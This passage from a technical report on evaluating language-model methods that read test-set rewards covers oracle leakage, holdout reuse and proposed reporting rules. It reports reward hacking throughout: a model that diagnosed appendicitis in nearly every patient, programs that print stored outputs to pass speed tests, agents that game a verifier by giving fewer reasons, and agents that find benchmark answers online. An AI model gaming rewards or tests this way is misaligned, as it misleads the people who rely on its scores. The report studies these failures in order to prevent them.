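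The training recipe explains much of this difference. Each question got 25 attempts, five in each of five passes. GRPO provides no training signal about correctness when all five attempts at a question receive the same reward. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 22% chance of producing a right answer in 25 attempts, so training often had no correct answer to reinforce on the hardest questions. The gap therefore measures how much this recipe gained from the answer key, which is much less than an oracle gains by using the key to decide when to stop or which answer to select.

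An average gap could also hide an advantage on hard questions. Chen and colleagues trained separate copies on each of five difficulty levels and found that the advantage of training on the tested problems grew with difficulty. The 7B copy trained on the hardest level scored 64.0% on its own training problems, compared with 52.0% for the original model. In a follow-up, training on that level raised the score on unseen problems of the same level by only 2.5 points, which suggests that the model had partly learned the particular problems. But the 3B model gained 3 points on its training problems and 25 on unseen ones.

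The scores on unseen problems also depend on r*. For each model in the follow-up, Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the same test set they used for its final score. They disclose this, but it favors checkpoints that scored well partly by chance. The 7B copy trained on the hardest problems averaged 81.5% across all levels, against 79.0% for the original model, and checkpoint selection could explain a difference that small.

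### Equalising familiarity with a task

Wang and Heckel train on test questions to make comparisons between models fairer. A model may score badly because it hasn't learned the form of answer a benchmark requires, while another model has already trained on similar questions. Wang and Heckel therefore give every model the same training before the test, first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions with majority votes as the reward. The first question teaches the model the basic form of the task, which prevents failures like the appendicitis result.

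Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially outscored the base model by an average of 27.07 points, but the extra training almost eliminated this lead. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model and kept an advantage. The extra training also made model rankings more consistent, raising the rank correlation between results on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics questions, from 0.58 to 0.91.

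Unequal access to r* can't explain these results, because every model gets the same treatment and its training uses the answer key for only one question. In some experiments that question comes from the benchmark. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, the scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models didn't merely settle on answers to particular test questions.

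They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The TTRL results on easy problems support this, since the untrained model seemed to fail on them for reasons other than mathematics. But the initial lead of 27.07 points comes from scores in the models' original papers, so differences in test conditions may account for part of it. The extra training may also make the base model give its best answer more reliably, as fine-tuning had already done for the models it was compared with. Someone who wants to use a model without further training would still benefit from the fine-tuned version.

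### Problems with a public score

On some problems, anyone can compute the true score without already knowing a solution. When a mathematician looks for a better way to pack circles into a square, a program can check that the circles don't overlap and calculate the score. Someone who wants faster code can time each version and compare its output with the original's. As with formal proofs, the user has r* before the search begins, so a method may evaluate it as often as its budget allows.

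*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to one problem at a time. Its method, TTT-Discover, makes many attempts at the problem and trains the model on the results. The running maximum, which is the best score so far, is the right measure for this kind of work because the user needs only one good solution and can tell which attempt was best.

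A new record is valid however many attempts it took, because other people can check it without knowing how the search found it. But a claim that one search method is better than another requires that both had equal access to the score. Suppose two searches produce solutions whose scores follow the same normal distribution. The best of 1,000 solutions averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.85. The larger search looks better only because it made ten times as many reward queries.

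Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare TTT-Discover with ThetaEvolve, an earlier method that also learns during the search, and report that TTT-Discover does significantly better with the same model and amount of compute. This is a sensible control, but it doesn't guarantee equal numbers of reward queries, because a method that uses less compute per attempt can test more candidates.

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compares updating a model's weights with keeping a memory of lessons from earlier attempts, inside the same search frameworks. The memory version scored better in every setting, across two frameworks, three models and five mathematical tasks. Both versions learn from the score, so access to it alone can't explain the difference. With Qwen3-8B in the TTT-Discover framework, the memory version also needed 82.8% to 84.6%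 less computation and ran in roughly half the time. The running times exclude evaluation, so if scoring a candidate takes an hour of simulation, the number of reward queries could matter more than either saving.

A fair comparison has to match the models as well as the queries. In Jiang, Qu and colleagues' *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model proposes strategies and is trained during the search, while a much stronger model with fixed weights turns those strategies into complete solutions. The tasks include packing shapes and speeding up GPU code. Comparing this system with a search that uses only the small model would wrongly attribute the stronger model's contribution to the training.

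Learning from the score alone can also narrow the range of solutions a search tries. *CURIO* (2026) adds a training signal that encourages exploration, and reports more varied programs than TTT-Discover's on two mathematical problems.

A long search has many chances to exploit mistakes in the program that computes the score. Suppose a speed test always uses the same input. A program that prints a stored copy of the correct output would pass in almost no time, and training would make such programs more likely. Testing the final program on inputs the search never used would expose the stored answer. The model that diagnosed appendicitis in nearly every patient exploited its majority-vote reward in a similar way.

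## Evaluation rules that remove or measure the advantage

Evaluators can withhold the test reward from every method, or they can give every method the same access to it and measure how much that access changes the scores. A careful paper reports results under both rules.

### Splitting a gain of 22 points

Suppose researchers test the following systems on 500 questions.

| System | Reward it reads on test prompts | Score, % |
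|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 40 |
| Method A | r* | 62 |
| Best-of-N, with as many queries as A | r* | 60 |
| Method A | A proxy that users would have | 45 |
| Rival B | None | 47 |

If the paper reported only the base model, A with r* and B, then A would lead the base model by 22 points and B would lead it by 15. But a user doesn't have r*. With the proxy, A scores 45 and keeps only 5 points of its 22-point lead, because the other 17 come from access to r*. In deployment, B scores higher than A, 47 to 45.

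The best-of-N row shows how much A's own idea contributes when both methods use the same oracle. Plain sampling with the oracle scores 20 points above the base model, and A scores only 2 points above plain sampling.

A better proxy would shrink the 17-point difference without any change to A. The table also lacks a row for best-of-N with the proxy. If that system scored 46, a user would do better to use it instead of A.

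The small differences are also much less certain than the 17-point difference, which amounts to 85 questions. A two-point lead is ten questions. If A and best-of-N disagree on 50 questions, A leads by two points when it wins 30 of them and loses 20. If the two methods were equally good, wins minus losses would have a standard deviation of about 7, so a lead of ten could easily be luck. The same is true of B's lead over A.

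### Eight rules

The table lists rules that would have produced the five scores above, or prevented a misleading one.

| Rule | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declare who reads which reward, on which prompts and how often | Readers take an oracle score for a deployable one | A paragraph of text and a query counter |
| Run the grader in a separate process whose output no method sees | Grades or answers leak through files, error messages or stored notes | Engineering time |
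| Fix one submitted answer per prompt before grading | The best of many attempts counts as the method's answer | The method needs its own way to choose |
| Freeze the method and test it on unseen prompts | Repairs to particular test items pass for learning | More data, and no credit for learning during the test |
| Give every baseline the same reward and number of queries | The method gets credit for its access | More computation |
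| Grade with a judge that the method never read | Exploiting a reward model's mistakes passes for quality | A second judge, with errors of its own |
| Label oracle results as upper bounds | Readers compare a ceiling with a rival's actual score | A less impressive headline |
| Rerun with the reward shuffled or removed | Extra attempts or longer prompts pass for learning from the reward | About twice the computation |

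The declaration should cover every component that reads a reward, including the rule that stops a loop and the developers who tune the system. This includes Zhao and colleagues' blind controller, which read the verdicts even though the agent did not. The account of EvoWeave is a good model. Every run starts with an empty memory, takes the test tasks in the benchmark's own order and shares nothing with other runs. Zhu and colleagues also disclose that they did not equalise the number of tokens each method could use, and they report actual consumption. For a method that retries, the declaration should add the number of reward queries per prompt.

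A separate grading process stops accidental leaks but not all leaks, so evaluators also need to read the agents' logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built software that can run agents in isolation from the benchmark's own code, and used a language model to search the agents' logs. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had found the correct answer online, in a public copy of the dataset or in a paper. They also found that an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real benchmark examples in its prompt. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard them.

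Fixing one answer is simple for a single run. If the system's output varies, researchers should repeat the whole run and average the submitted scores, because keeping only the best run would again use the test-set reward to select answers. They can still report coverage beside the submitted score, as Kwok and colleagues do in their three-number reports.

Two recent papers on prompt optimisation freeze the prompt before testing it. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) chooses prompts using only a training set, then tests the winner unchanged on separate questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) searches on 24 tasks, then compares the original and optimised prompts on 500 tasks from 254 topics not used in the search. The optimised prompt's average reward was 0.079 higher, which is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new topics. However, the search and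 the test used the same reward, so a different judge might not rate the reports as better.

Freezing a method can show that its gains do not carry over to new tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) optimises agents on one batch of tasks and then introduces a second. GEPA, the prompt search that ACE competed with, improved strongly on the first batch but showed weak or negative transfer to the second.

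A frozen test needs enough prompts to be informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that hides test cases from the agents and releases only the overall pass rate. On its largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper treats these similar gains as evidence of generalisation, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases, which is weak evidence. Its other held-out sets have four to eight cases, and the paper acknowledges that they detect little beyond gross failure.

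A comparison that gives each method the same number of queries can still be unfair if the baseline has a poor prompt, an unsuitable token limit or a parser that fails to recognise its answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported scores for the untrained model well below the official or standardised figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation.

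The separate judge is easiest to justify when researchers can compute the true reward exactly. Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and Gangadharan G (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built such a setting from rules about who may access what, with 124,416 possible situations. A program can list every minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision. They trained models against seven kinds of flawed verifier and scored every response with the exact verifier. They could therefore measure exploitation directly, as a rise in the flawed reward without a matching rise in the exact one.

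Most tasks have no exact verifier. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains with one language-model judge and grades with stronger ones, but it acknowledges that the stronger judges may share biases. Scoring each method under several rewards, as Amatya and colleagues did, makes a shared bias easier to notice.

The label "upper bound" fits only systems that choose among finished answers, not those that extract information from the scores.

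For the last control, shuffling is usually better than deletion. If researchers randomly reassign the rewards among the attempts, the method still sees the same attempts, the same numbers and a prompt of the same length, and only the link between attempt and reward disappears. Kwon and colleagues use a harsher version, in which they flip the rewards. Chandak and colleagues quote a result of this kind from the paper *Spurious Rewards*, in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 28.8 points and training it with random rewards raised it by 21.4. On those figures, the content of the reward accounts for only 7.4 points.

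Chandak and colleagues object that the untrained model's score was too low, which would inflate both gains. That would not change the 7.4-point difference between them, because both gains are measured from the same baseline. The difference may not hold for other models, though. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so a control run on one model can't replace a control run on another.

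### Average scores leak too

Even if a grader returns only an average over the whole test set, someone who collects enough averages can work out the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove this in *The Ladder* with a construction that needs no model. Their setting is a competition on a platform like Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions for hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

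Suppose a test set has n hidden labels, each 0 or 1. The entrant submits k lists of random guesses and keeps the lists that score above 50%. The final submission uses the majority guess among the kept lists for each label.

Luck moves the average of n coin flips by roughly 1/√n, so each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, by an amount of that order. A vote over many such lists adds up the small advantages. With probability at least 2/3, the final score is at least

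1/2 + c√(k/n),

where c is a positive constant. A normal approximation puts it at about 0.23 when k is much smaller than n. Four times as many submissions therefore double the bias.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. By the approximation, 400 submissions would raise the public score to about 57%. The final submission would still score about 50% on the other 8,000 labels, because the public scores contain no information about them.

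The construction also works on a language-model benchmark. Suppose two prompts give different answers to each of 500 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is right. A developer who picks between them at random for each question averages 50%. After seeing the total scores of 100 such mixtures, the developer could submit the best one, which would score about 56%, or use the construction's vote, which would score about 60%. With 400 mixtures, the figures are about 57% and 69%. With k mixtures, the gain from picking the best grows roughly with √(log k), while the gain from voting grows with √k. Neither procedure improves accuracy on new questions.

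Few developers would do this on purpose, but an automated search that keeps and merges the better variants does something similar. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a search loop driven by a language model as this kind of repeated user of a test set. It reports that frontier models write programs fitted to the benchmark even when nothing in the task encourages cheating.

In practice, overfitting to test sets has often been small. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies that built fresh test sets, as well as *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, in which Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analyzed over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Improvements on the old benchmarks largely carried over to new data. Blum and Hardt saw little overfitting in 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition. They suggest that people who only check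 whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best learn very little from the scores.

That explanation depends on how the searcher uses the scores, and automated agents can use them much more thoroughly than human competitors. *What Fits* tests such agents by having one search with a validation set, then giving a fresh agent only a short prompt and the training data. If the fresh agent can rebuild the result, it can't depend on many quirks of the validation set. The same agents could be steered into overfitting when they had access to the validation data itself, so past experience with human competitors is only partly reassuring.

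### A holdout that survives reuse

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for consulting a holdout (test) set repeatedly. To show how ordinary reuse can fail, the researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label on both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

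Thresholdout controls the analyst's access to the holdout. For each proposed classifier, it compares the average score on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

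With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout reports 70% for a prompt that scores 70% on the training questions and 68% on the holdout. For a prompt that scores 75% and 66%, it reports a figure near 66%, and the budget falls by one. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about the four-point threshold. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

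In principle, the guarantee holds even if the number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. It also requires examples drawn independently from one distribution, which a benchmark of hand-picked problems may not satisfy.

The sample sizes are the larger obstacle. For 100 queries, a budget of 10 overfitting ones, and answers all within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem gives a holdout of about 55 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less data. But many language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. With 500 in each set, the two averages would differ by more than four points about a fifth of the time by chance, and those false alarms would soon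 use up the budget.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder gives a weaker guarantee but is easier to run. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is one point and the best score is 62%. A submission that scores 62.4% gets the answer 62%, and one that scores 63.6% gets 64%, rounded to the nearest point. Entrants never see small chance improvements, so the random lists in the voting attack mostly give them no useful information.

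According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder's proven bound requires about a million examples for an error of 0.01, though the algorithm may do better in practice. An entrant can also defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, because every account starts without a previous best.

### Choosing prompts, settings and checkpoints

None of this requires a leaderboard. Dwork and colleagues list tuning settings and checking a stopping condition among the ordinary ways people reuse a holdout, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) makes the same point about early stopping. A developer who tries several prompts on the test set and reports the best one has had access to r* through its average, even if the method itself never reads a reward.

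In the worked example, B led A by two points in deployment. Suppose B's developers had tried three equally good prompts on the 500 test questions and reported the best score. If chance affected each prompt's score independently, this would add about 1.9 points to B's reported score, almost as much as the lead. Prompts for the same model tend to succeed on the same questions, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Trying more prompts would increase it.

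*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents the effect on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. During the period studied, some companies could test several models privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. Submitting several variants can help even when the underlying models are identical.

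The cleanest rule is to make every choice using validation prompts and run the test once. If developers have already looked at the test scores, they should report how many versions they tried. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging entrants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score. This leaves less test data for the final comparison, but it works regardless of how developers used the earlier scores.

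The Ladder's idea is also useful for tuning on a validation set. One version accepts a new system only if it beats the old one by more than the standard error of the difference, estimated from the data. With 500 questions and two prompts that disagree on 50 of them, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points. A developer who ignores smaller improvements will sometimes reject a better prompt, but will also accept fewer prompts that scored higher only by chance.

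### Checklists and a stress test

In June 2024, Kamoi and colleagues published a checklist for research on self-correction, the most detailed for any of the methods in this report's earlier cases. Researchers using it first state which of three claims they are testing: that a model can correct itself unaided, that it can do so with outside information, or that the final answers are better than those of other methods. All three claims require experiments without oracle information.

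The other requirements depend on the claim. To show that a model can improve its answers, researchers must give it a strong prompt for the first answer. If the correction stage can search the web, the first answer should also draw on a search, as far as possible. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison that breaks this rule unfair, even if every part of the system would work in deployment. To show that self-correction beats other methods, researchers must compare it with strong baselines, such as a majority vote, that use a comparable amount of computation.

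The ban on oracles is stricter than the protocol above, which allows an oracle result if it is labeled and compared with a baseline that has equal access. The ban is simpler to enforce, but it would also rule out using oracles to diagnose self-correction. The checklist includes comparable computation but not reward queries. That omission is reasonable if nobody may use an oracle, but two methods with a legitimate reward can use equal computation and make very different numbers of queries.

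*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for agents whose search includes a verifier. The paper's agent designs machine-learning systems by choosing input features, a model type and settings, and it gives reasons for its choices. The verifier tests each reason by reversing it. For example, if the agent claims that a feature matters, the verifier removes the feature, retrains the system and measures how far accuracy falls. The verifier's score is the average fall over the reasons tested.

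An agent could raise that average by giving fewer reasons. Suppose it gives eight and only two matter, with a fall of four points each, so the average is one point. If the agent drops the other six, the average rises to four, although the system it designed is the same.

Before asking whether an agent exploits a verifier, Lee and colleagues measure whether it had any incentive to. Their pressure ratio is

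average of (weight × verifier score) / standard deviation of accuracy,

calculated over the designs the agent tries. In their original system the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, so the verifier hardly affected the search objective. The absence of cheating in such a system is no evidence that the verifier is robust. The ratio can also miss influence. The same system used the verifier to break ties between final designs, which changed the chosen design in 5 of 18 runs.

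Lee and colleagues then raised the weight until the ratio reached 63.7 on one dataset, but the agent still didn't shorten its lists of reasons. Its feedback never mentioned how many reasons it had given, and each run tried at most 38 designs, so it had little chance to discover the trick. When a prompt explained the scoring and asked for fewer reasons, the lists shrank by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets, which shows that the agent could game the verifier even though the search hadn't led it to do so.

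A further experiment relates to the rule about fixing an answer before grading. The agent could query the verifier up to four times before it committed to a design and its reasons. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share of tested reasons that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Reporting only the pass rate would have shown an improvement. Part of the fall may be an artefact of the scoring, which caps the results of small designs, because all the designs selected with verifier access on that dataset were small. Pass rates rose and lists shortened on four datasets, but most of these changes were within the variation between repeated runs.

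These results come from one verifier, one language model and three runs per condition, and Lee and colleagues call them preliminary. Their proposed standard is still sensible. Under it, researchers report the pressure ratio, count claims separately from scores, check that an agent can carry out an exploit before concluding that it resists one, and measure quality on data the verifier hasn't used. The capability check should be used more widely, because a search that finds no exploit is reassuring only if it had a realistic chance of finding one.

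### Methods built for real feedback

People who build coding agents or office assistants may object that strict blindness tests their systems under conditions nobody will use them in. A blind score would undervalue both, because a coding agent works worse when it can't run tests, and an assistant with a frozen memory can't do what it was designed to do.

The objection is right when it's applied to hiding all feedback from a method. Kamoi and colleagues accept a version of it in a separate checklist for negative results. Researchers who report that self-correction fails must state that they tested it under weak conditions if they didn't give the model tools that real applications would have. The protocol hides the grader's output but lets a method read any signal that its users would have. For an assistant that learns while in use, an online score with realistic feedback should be reported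 beside the frozen score.

What users have can change the ranking. In the worked example, suppose that users can supply r* on a share s of their prompts, that these prompts are no easier or harder than the rest, and that A falls back on its proxy elsewhere. A then scores

62s + 45(1 − s),

which exceeds B's 47 once s is greater than 2/17, or about 12%. For someone proving formal theorems, s is 1 and A's 62 is a deployable score. For someone asking factual questions, s is close to 0 and B is the better choice.

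The developers of A can fairly object if a paper reports only the 45 that A scored without the reward. But they still have to show that their users would have the signal as often, as promptly and as accurately as the experiment assumed. If r* is available to A's users, it is available to B's users too. B scored 47 without any reward, so comparing it with A's 62 is unfair until someone runs B with the same reward and the same number of queries.
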